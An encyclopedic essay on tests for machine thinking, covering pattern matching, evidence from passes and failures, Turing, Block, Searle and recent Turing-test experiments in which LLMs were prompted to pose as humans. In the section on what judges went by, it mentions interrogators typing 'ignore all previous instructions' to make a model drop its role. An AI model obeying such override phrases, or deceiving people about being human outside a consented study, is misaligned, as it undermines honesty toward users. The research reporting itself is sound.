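# Testing whether a machine is thinking

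## What "thinking" and "pattern matching" mean, and what a test must separate

A test for machine thinking is a procedure for distinguishing a machine that reaches its answers by thinking from one that reaches the same answers some other way. The British mathematician Alan Turing opened the modern discussion in 1950, when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a conversational game. The matter stayed largely hypothetical for decades, until the arrival of large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to answer questions, work through problems or act on a user's behalf. A persistent suspicion is that LLMs match patterns, meaning that they produce a particular output because the input resembles earlier cases.

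The evidence so far can support either the view that AI models think or the view that they only match patterns. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus discusses a critique by Apple researchers, who reported that reasoning models suffer "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions, and the gold medals that similar models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Neither result settles much until we define "thinking" and "pattern matching".

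### A working definition of thinking

"Thinking" is not really a scientific term, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell remarked on WBUR's *Brainwaves* in February 2026, and its meaning has shifted over time, often in response to AI. Any definition is therefore partly a choice. A workable one is that to think is to have states that represent something, and to move from one to another because of what they represent.

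A state represents something if it is about that thing and can be right or wrong about it. For example, the belief that Paris is north of London is about two cities and is false. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, treats judging that something is so as the central case of thinking, but also counts wondering, believing and desiring.

The second half of the definition concerns how one thought leads to another. Someone who believes that whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale comes to believe that Moby Dick is a mammal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thought processes are causal chains of mental representations like this one, in which each step makes sense given what the representations mean. A chain can look right and still fail this condition. *Inferential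 Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) describes an imaginary person who eats a banana every morning and spends the evenings contemplating it. Eventually, the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" brings up "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" out of habit. The second thought does follow from the first, given that bananas are yellow, but the person no longer thinks it for that reason.

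Philosophers disagree about what "because" means in the working definition. Fodor thought that the machinery of the mind, like a computer, responds only to the form of its symbols, under rules that preserve the correspondence between form and meaning. His critics insist that meaning itself makes a causal difference. The working definition fits both views, but other philosophers would still reject it. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, would find it too broad because they hold that thinkers are by nature rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, count mere association as a form of thought, so they would find it too narrow.

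Three neighbouring notions need keeping apart from thinking.

Intelligence is roughly how well a system performs across a range of tasks, though AI researchers have no agreed definition of it. Thinking can be unintelligent. For example, a person who reasons "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is still thinking, even though the conclusion doesn't follow.

Understanding means grasping what one's thoughts are about well enough to use them. A student who has learned from a textbook only that gluons are bosons and that bosons have whole-number spin can infer that gluons have whole-number spin while understanding almost nothing about gluons, bosons or spin.

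A state is conscious if being in it feels like something. A toothache is conscious but isn't a thought, and some thinking seems to happen unconsciously. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds and then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they did not consciously see it. The conclusion q then came more readily. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p did not come more readily. Familiarity with p and q from the statement would have helped equally in both directions, so people seem to have drawn the valid inference without being aware of it.

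### Four things that go by the name of pattern matching

Psychologists use a story about a boy called Maxi to test whether children grasp that other people can have false beliefs. Maxi's chocolate is in the blue cupboard, and while he is out, someone moves it to the green one. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it. A child who keeps track of what Maxi believes will correctly say the blue cupboard. But van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that a language model could produce the same answer from memory, or from surface cues that happen to go with it. "Pattern matching" covers at least four such ways of reaching the answer.

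One kind of pattern matching is verbatim recall. If a test story and its answer are in the training text, a model can reproduce the answer without working it out.

Another is surface statistics, meaning facts about which words tend to appear near each other. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense from 2011, asks what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Text about repairing roofs is much more common than text about repairing trees, so word frequencies alone favour the right answer. The journalist Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, reports that Elazar and colleagues gave nonsensical versions of these sentences to RoBERTa, an early language model. It still chose the "right" answer at least 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Van Duijn and colleagues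 describe a later study in which McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one. That difference should matter much less to somebody applying the code letter by letter. Newer reasoning models do much better on such tasks, though their accuracy still varies with how probable the output is.

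A machine can also use shallow heuristics, or rules of thumb. The rule "name the place where the object was first put" solves the Maxi story, even with new names, new furniture and words that have never appeared together, but it involves no idea of belief. The rule fails if the cupboards have transparent doors, because Maxi can then see where the chocolate is.

The fourth, association, is the hardest to tell from thought because it can link genuine representations. *Associationist Theories of Thought*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of salt and pepper, where one idea calls up the other because the two have so often come together. Someone can associate "green" with "toucan" without judging that any toucan is green. Similarly, a representation of Maxi might call up a representation of the blue cupboard without any thought about what Maxi believes. This is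 not thinking on the working definition, because the step results from past pairing rather than from the content of the representations. Gottlieb and colleagues would call it a humbler kind of thinking, and they suspect it is the only kind LLMs do, if LLMs think at all.

The boundaries blur in practice (a network may well learn its rules of thumb from word statistics), but the differences matter when designing a test. "It's just pattern matching" covers four hypotheses, and evidence against one may be no evidence against another. A freshly written story rules out recall but not the other three. Making the doors transparent rules out one particular heuristic, but perhaps not others.

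### How a language model comes by its answers

An LLM starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Mitchell's example on WBUR is "This morning for breakfast, I ate", after which "a bowl of oatmeal" should get a high probability and "a pile of children's blocks" a very low one. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

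The resulting model continues text, and developers then fine-tune it to make it a chatbot. In one common method, people rate the model's replies, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and further training adjusts the first model's parameters to favour replies that the second model rates highly.

When someone uses the finished model, its parameters normally stay fixed. The network computes probabilities for the next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how likely the program is to pick a token other than the most probable one. When the temperature is above zero, the same model can give different answers to the same question, which is one reason a single answer is poor evidence.

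A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers typically give the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and train it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the chain to keep track of intermediate results and can use more computation on harder problems. But the reward often depends only on the final answer, so the training does not guarantee that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

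Gottlieb and colleagues, following Millière and Buckner, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model does not think because it predicts tokens. A training objective determines which outputs count as good, but not how the network produces them. Given the text "27 + 62 =", a network could look up the answer in a stored table of sums, or it could add the digits and carry. Both methods would score alike in training if the table covered every training problem, so finding out which one a network uses requires a further test. Nouha Dziri's team ran such a test, in a study that Ananya describes, by training GPT-3 on nearly all multiplication problems up to four digits by two. The model was almost perfect on problems it had seen in training but did poorly on ones it had not. The team also found that models could reach a correct final answer through intermediate steps that were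 completely wrong. These results are evidence against thinking in those older models on that task. But the results could have been the opposite under the same objective, so the objective alone is not evidence that a model thinks or that it doesn't.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

A pass counts in favour of thinking only so far as a thinker is likelier to pass than a non-thinker. Probability theory makes this exact:

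odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a thinker passes ÷ chance that a non-thinker passes)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. For a failure, the same formula holds with the chances of failing.

In an invented example, thinkers pass a test 90% of the time and pattern matchers pass it 80% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the machine thinks by 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, so the test is hardly worth running. If pattern matchers passed only 5% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 18. The table starts from a 20% chance that the machine thinks.

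| Pattern matchers pass | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | odds × 1.125; 20% becomes 22% | odds × 0.5; 20% becomes 11% |
| 5% of the time | odds × 18; 20% becomes 82% | odds × 0.105; 20% becomes 2.6% |

Failing the easy test is more informative than passing it. Evidence from easy tests also accumulates slowly. Ten passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, multiply the odds by about 3.2 if the tests are independent. If a machine can pass all ten using one rule of thumb, the ten passes provide little more evidence than one.

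The denominator of the ratio depends on which of the four kinds of pattern matching the non-thinking machines use. Suppose only 5% of machines that rely on recall pass a new test, but 80% of machines that rely on a heuristic do. If a non-thinker is equally likely to be either, the average pass rate is 42.5% and the ratio drops from 18 to about 2.1. Designers who considered only recall would greatly overestimate the test's strength.

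Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data, weakens a test in a similar way. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of two well-known benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, were in GPT-4's training data. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders mostly cannot check for contamination. If a leak raises the pass rate of pattern matchers from 5% to 80%, a pass on the same test favors thinking over pattern matching by a factor of only 1.125, down from 18.

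Failures can also mislead, because a system may have an ability without showing it on a test. Linguists and psychologists therefore distinguish competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. A child may fail the Maxi test because the wording of the question confused her. A model with only pre-training may assign the higher probability to the right ending but be unable to answer in the required format. Van Duijn and colleagues note that comparisons with people can also be unfair when the human participants get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither. In the invented example, suppose that awkward formatting cuts the pass rate of thinkers from 90% to 40%, while pattern matchers stay at 5%. A failure then multiplies the odds that the system is thinking by 0.63 instead of 0.105, which makes it a mild hint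 rather than nearly decisive evidence.

### Where the evidence can come from

Behavioural tests treat the machine as a black box and score its output. They work on any system, even if its maker discloses nothing, and they allow direct comparison with people. The worries about recall, shortcuts and formatting all apply to them.

Architectural tests are based on how a machine is built. Chalmers describes and rejects one such argument: genuine thought requires senses, language models have none, and so they lack genuine thought. Leaked test items cannot invalidate this kind of argument, but it depends on its premise about what thought requires, and Chalmers argues that a thinker without senses is possible.

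Mechanistic tests examine the computation inside the trained network. In the Maxi case, researchers might first train a small classifier to read from the network's internal activity where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, as distinct from where it actually is. If the classifier succeeded, it would show that the network contains this information, but not that the network uses it. So the researchers would next change the encoded belief from blue to green and see whether the model now answers "green". Van Duijn and colleagues rate this as the strongest sort of evidence for claims about machine cognition, but also as scarce, because it requires access to a model's parameters and so comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks. Even a change in the answer would not rule out that the model had merely associated Maxi with the blue cupboard, because overwriting blue with green could change its answer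 in that case too.

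## Thought experiments on whether behaviour can settle the question

Looking inside a machine is useful only if its behaviour can't settle whether it is thinking. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether behaviour is enough, mostly by imagining machines that nobody could build.

### Descartes and Turing

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests for telling a person from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first was conversation. He granted that a machine might speak when touched, asking what the person wanted if touched in one place and crying out in pain if touched in another. But he denied that it could arrange its words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second test was action. He thought a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, revealing that it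 worked by the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

Descartes thought of reason as a universal instrument that works in every situation, whereas each part of a machine suits one particular action. A machine without reason would therefore need a separate part for every situation it might meet, and he thought it practically impossible to fit enough parts into one machine. This is a claim about engineering, so it doesn't rule out an imaginary machine that does have a part for every situation, which is more or less what the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981.

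Unlike Descartes, who expected conversation to expose machines, Turing expected them to learn to converse convincingly. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine may lie, or pause before giving a wrong answer to a sum, while the person tries to help the interrogator. As a standard for comparison, Turing first described a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, then asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man. He predicted that an average interrogator would eventually have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

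Many commentators, including Block, have taken the game as a definition of intelligence. In his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, Jack Copeland argues that this is a mistake. Turing called the game a "criterion" and accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would always lose. Losing therefore shows little, but Turing held that this possibility need not worry us if a machine wins.

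Turing also answered the objection that thinking requires consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same standard would apply to other people, yet we politely assume that they all think. He then imagined an interrogator questioning a machine about a sonnet. The interrogator suggests changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "a spring day", and the machine answers that the line wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody would welcome the comparison. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could consistently answer like this.

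That is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty. It is weaker against someone who only wants the same grounds for a machine as for a person, because we also know that other people have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. We don't have that evidence for a machine built to imitate conversation. Turing didn't claim to have explained consciousness, but he thought we could decide whether machines think without explaining it first.

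### Winning as evidence

The philosopher James Moor pointed out in 1976 that if "Can machines think?" is too meaningless to discuss, nobody can say whether the imitation game is a good replacement for it. He proposed keeping the original question and treating success in the game as inductive evidence that a machine thinks, a conclusion that later evidence could overturn.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, recounts the exchange that followed. Douglas Stalker objected that following a computational procedure explained a machine's success better than thinking did. Moor answered that thinking explained it at least as well. The two explanations may not compete, since a thinker might think by following a computational procedure. The odds that a successful machine is thinking depend on how likely a procedure without thought is to succeed.

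Daniel Dennett argued in 1985 that an unintelligent machine is extremely unlikely to win the imitation game. He compared the game to a quick test of whether a city is great. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, and a small town could rig the test by importing them all. But hardly any town would pass without also having countless other things that great cities have. Dennett thought that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, because the interrogator can take the conversation anywhere. He called the game "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and defied anyone to improve on it.

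Dennett had in mind an interrogator who tries hard to catch the machine out. One of his sample questions was a pronoun puzzle of the kind that the Winograd Schema Challenge later used. RoBERTa scored better than chance on nonsensical versions of such puzzles, which suggests that simple tricks can answer a single question that looks demanding, so his case has to rest on the freedom to ask follow-up questions. It also has to assume that nobody has prepared the machine for the test without giving it the wider abilities that passing is meant to indicate. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human conversation, so it is unusually well prepared for this test, and we can be less sure that its other abilities match.

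### Block's lookup table

Shieber describes the disagreement about the game as one between people who think intelligence is like a cold and people who think it is like fluency in Italian. A cold has a hidden cause, so a boy who wants to stay home from school can fake the symptoms. But it makes no sense to say that somebody who has just chatted in perfect Italian for an hour was only faking fluency, because being able to speak like that is what fluency is.

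In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block tried to show that intelligence is more like the cold. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He first made the opposing view as strong as he could.

Human judges are unreliable. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, was good at fooling people in short conversations, and a prejudiced judge might reject a real thinker for having a machine-like style. So Block removed the judge and supposed, for the sake of argument, that we could define a sensible reply without one. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, so that someone who is paralysed or playing dumb still counts. The resulting view, which Block goes on to argue against, is that anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.

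1. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that people could type in an hour.
2. The strings that make up a sensible conversation are therefore also finite in number. A very large team could in principle write them all down, perhaps choosing each reply to suit the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. A simple machine could then use the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
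4. The machine has a sensible reply in store for every remark at every point in the hour, so it has the capacity to respond sensibly.
5. But it only searches and copies. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine that Block calls psychologism.

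The argument depends almost entirely on the fifth step. Block supports it by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and typed it in. He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once, and whom we stop admiring when we find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

One objection is that every programmed machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce things none of its makers had thought of, and those would be its own work. His verdict on the machine in his thought experiment, which looks up stored replies, doesn't ultimately depend on authorship. He would still call it unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary.

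The machine also fails to meet the working definition of thinking. It might answer "Moby Dick is a whale" with "Then he's a mammal", but only because the second sentence comes after the first on its tape. If the team had written "Then he's a teapot" instead, the machine would have typed that. Its step from one sentence to the other doesn't depend on what they mean, although the team considered their meaning when writing them.

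Block's argument excludes one kind of processing without requiring any particular other kind. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write for academic journals just as we do, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He says only that intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, and admits that he wishes he could say more about what that is.

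Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not just its processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block had considered one possible sign in its behaviour, that a machine with old tapes couldn't discuss the latest news. He answered that the programmers could simulate an intelligent castaway who had heard no news for 25 years. A real castaway could learn the news from the interrogator and then discuss it, but the machine would have stored replies for that conversation too.

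Another reply accepts Block's example but denies that it undermines Turing's test. The mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy had described a similar machine in 1956, and Copeland argues that an imaginable winner that doesn't think would refute the test only if "thinking" were defined as "winning the imitation game". Turing needed to claim only that winners think in the actual world, where nobody can store or search such a table. When his colleague Max Newman mentioned a chess program that would need thousands of millions of years to work through every variation, Turing replied that "all the real technical difficulty" lay in the time factor.

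Block also anticipated this kind of reply. He says the laws that forbid the table are laws of physics about how much information fits in a given space, not laws about minds, so they can't establish what intelligence is. He is right, but someone testing an actual machine wants to know how it produces its answers, and for that purpose a physical limit is as good a reason as any to rule out a table.

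### The size of the table

Block himself put the number of strings at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He took an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. The vocabulary of a language model gives an equally hopeless figure for a much shorter exchange. If there are 50,000 possible tokens and the conversation is 500 tokens long, the number of possible sequences is

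50,000⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10²³⁴⁹

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

This overstates what the machine needs. Block also describes a version that stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator contributes half the tokens, the tree has to cover only 50,000²⁵⁰ possibilities. Most of those are gibberish, which one stock reply could handle. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about five bits per word. At that rate, the interrogator's 250 tokens, or roughly 188 words, carry about 940 bits, so there are about 2⁹⁴⁰ possibilities for the interrogator's side of a plausible conversation.

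| What the table has to cover | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| Every sequence of 500 tokens | about 10²³⁴⁹ |
| Only the interrogator's 250 tokens | about 10¹¹⁷⁵ |
| Only the interrogator's 250 tokens, in plausible English | about 10²⁸³ |

Even the smallest of these would require each atom in the universe to store about 10²⁰³ replies.

Shieber uses these numbers to defend Turing. He first needs to infer how a machine would do in all the conversations it could have from the ones it has had. Suppose that an interrogator picks k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and that the machine responds sensibly in more than 75% of those k. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of such a good result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber compares this to the interactive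 proofs of computer science, in which repeated questioning establishes a claim with a tiny chance of error.

A machine that could handle half of all possible conversations by memory alone would need storage that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber assumes, very generously, that the universe could store one bit in every region 10⁻³⁵ metres across, and rounds the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A lookup table of that size would cover conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the table would cover less than five minutes.

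So any physically possible machine that reliably passes even a short test can't be looking up its replies in a complete table. The argument requires that the interrogator can ask anything and that the machine's makers don't know the questions in advance. Readers can't tell from a transcript that either condition held, so Shieber thinks a conversation should convince only the person who conducted it, unless others have reason to trust that person.

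A real machine would run out of room for a complete table much sooner than the universe would. An LLM with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's method, a complete table would outgrow that after about nine words. But the same storage could hold trillions of characters of well-compressed text, enough to recall a great many of the conversations that people are likely to start. Another method would have to handle the rest, and it need not involve thinking. Block suggested that a machine built only to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's.

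Some tricks work in many cases, such as the one-line rule that solves any number of stories like Maxi's. A machine could be compact because it had found thousands of shallow regularities like this one, and Shieber's calculation would not rule it out. He says that he has answered only Block's argument and that another might succeed. He has shown that a complete table has practically no chance of passing, so the chance that a non-thinker passes now depends on how well compact shortcuts work in an open-ended conversation. No thought experiment can settle that, because it is an empirical question.

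### Searle's Chinese room

Block also imagined compact machines that would never run out of storage. One simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body. Another uses a complete psychological theory of the person to work out what he or she would say next. Block called these machines "arguably" unintelligent. He later thought this went too far, Shieber reports, but John Searle had no such doubts.

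*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to some researchers' claim that programs that answered questions about simple stories literally understood them. For example, given a story in which a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program correctly answers that he didn't eat it. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes other characters out. Unknown to him, the slips he receives are questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still understands no Chinese.

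In later work, he set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shape is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

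Few critics dispute that programs are formal or that thoughts are about things. The room is meant to support the third premise, and most critics who reply to it argue that it doesn't.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component of the room, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the slips of paper, understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, he argues, and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

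This answer assumes that if the system understood Chinese, the man containing it would too. Defenders of the systems reply deny that. If you asked the man about the hamburger in English, he would have no idea what you meant, but if you asked in Chinese, you would get a good answer. Perhaps he is running a second mind without sharing its thoughts, much as a computer can run a program written for a different type of computer. That possibility makes the man's ignorance poor evidence that nothing in the system understands Chinese, though it doesn't prove that a second mind exists.

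According to the robot reply, the room doesn't understand because it is isolated from the world. If the program controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for a hamburger could have the right causal connections to actual hamburgers. Searle first responds that anyone who makes this reply has given up the claim that the program alone is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese characters, and some of the characters he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know any of this and understands no more than before. His answer again relies on what the man inside can notice. Someone who thinks symbols get their meaning from their causal connections would say that the robot's symbols have meaning whether or not the man can tell.

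Searle gives the same verdict on a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes seem to understand Chinese, but it isn't clear how far to trust such impressions. Block discusses an objection by the philosopher William Lycan to a similar thought experiment of Block's. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing around, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience, even though they do. Block's verdict on the lookup table seems safer because he can base it on a specific feature of the machine, the extreme simplicity of its processing. The rulebook in Searle's room, by contrast, could be as complicated as you like.

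Block and Searle agree that good answers don't guarantee thought, but they disagree about what is missing. In terms of the working definition, Block's machine fails because its transitions have nothing to do with what its sentences mean. Searle denies that the symbols mean anything to the machine at all. Block would accept some symbol-manipulating systems as intelligent, provided that the causal relations among their internal states mirror the relations among ours. Searle holds that no arrangement of symbols is enough for thought. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does, but he attributes its thinking to its particular causal powers rather than to any program it runs.

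If Block is right, researchers could in principle find out whether an LLM thinks by learning enough about how it processes information. On Searle's view, even a complete description of the computation would not be enough, because researchers would also have to know which physical powers produce understanding. Searle gave no test for those powers.

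## Conversation tests and the imitation game

Even if conversation can't prove that a machine thinks, it might provide evidence, depending on how well a machine can converse without thinking. For decades, machines conversed too badly for anyone to find out. From 1991 to 2019, the annual Loebner Prize offered $25,000 for a chatbot that could fool half the judges in Turing's three-party game, but nobody ever won the $25,000 (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, *A Rigorous Turing Test*, 2026). LLMs have since done much better, although experimenters disagree about whether they have passed Turing's test.

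### A machine that people took for human

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint March 2025) ran the game with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages.

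"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" tested two LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some recent news and other facts that the participants would know. The persona prompt also told it to behave like a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with only the minimal prompt, and ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s.

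ELIZA was included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. A machine passes if interrogators choose it as the human about half the time, but random guessing would give any machine the same result. If interrogators can reliably spot ELIZA, they aren't just guessing.

The table gives each machine's win rate, meaning the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

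| Machine | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so they could tell some machines from people. With the persona prompt, neither LLM did significantly worse than chance in either group, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

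GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% means that interrogators picked up on some difference between it and the human witnesses but usually misjudged which was human. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time, so the two were not strictly indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen suggest that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

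Five minutes may not be long enough to expose a machine, so the experiment was repeated with 205 online participants, who played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. LLaMa had won 65% of its five-minute games with online participants. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but a drop of that size could easily be chance.

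### A machine that almost nobody mistook

Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and tried to follow Turing's 1950 description more closely than anyone had before. Interrogators sat in a separate room with two laptops, chatted for as long as they liked, and then labelled one laptop "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER". They were right in 36 of 37 games. Other participants played Turing's comparison game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of 37 games.

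The experimenters suggest that short time limits may explain why earlier studies found machines passing. Their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine. But the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and GPT-5 and LLaMa still did well in games of 15 minutes. Time is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between their results and the earlier ones, though this evidence isn't decisive because interrogators who found the choice easy may have stopped early.

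The model and its instructions are a more plausible explanation for the poor result. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student and make grammatical errors, but also to answer "in formal language", use no more than two sentences, and seldom ask a question back. This is nearly the opposite of a slangy young introvert. With the minimal prompt, the later GPT-4o had won only 17% of its games with student interrogators, so a poor result for GPT-4-Turbo is not surprising. But GPT-4-Turbo won only 3%, and the difference may come from the unlimited time, the interrogators' practice beforehand, or the concentration that a single game in a quiet room allows.

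The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other. One older model's failure with one prompt is not enough to justify the New Zealand team's conclusion that claims about GPT-4.5 with a persona are "premature". To find out which difference mattered, somebody would have to run the same model with the same prompt under both sets of rules.

Temtsin and colleagues make a stronger point about the pass mark, which most experimenters set at 50%. Turing's own standard was how often interrogators are wrong in the man-and-woman game, and the Canterbury interrogators were wrong 57% of the time. With a pass mark of 57%, GPT-4.5 would still have passed comfortably, while GPT-5 and LLaMa would have been within two points of it. But the 57% comes from only 37 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%.

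The largest experiment dropped the direct comparison between a person and a machine. In the online game *Human or Not?*, over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner, either another player or an LLM with a persona. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but in only 60% of games against a machine. They must therefore have recognised people more than 68% of the time, while they mistook machines for people 40% of the time. Machines fooled many players but were still distinguishable from people. Human partners could also pretend to be machines, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

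### What the judges went by

Turing imagined interrogators asking about sonnets, sums and chess, but the interrogators in San Diego and on Prolific mostly made small talk. Jones and Bergen found questions about the witness's day or personal details in 61% of the five-minute games, and questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% included a test of knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. Many cited only a gut feeling.

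Interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. They were also unusually accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a well-known way of getting an LLM to drop its role. Few people tried this, so it isn't clear whether it helped or whether better interrogators happened to do it.

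The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing any of its parameters, and it seems unlikely that slang made the model twice as good at thinking. The prompt may have revealed an ability the model already had, but that ability was sounding like a particular sort of person. This differs from the Maxi test, where clearer wording can help a child pass by letting her show what she knows about beliefs.

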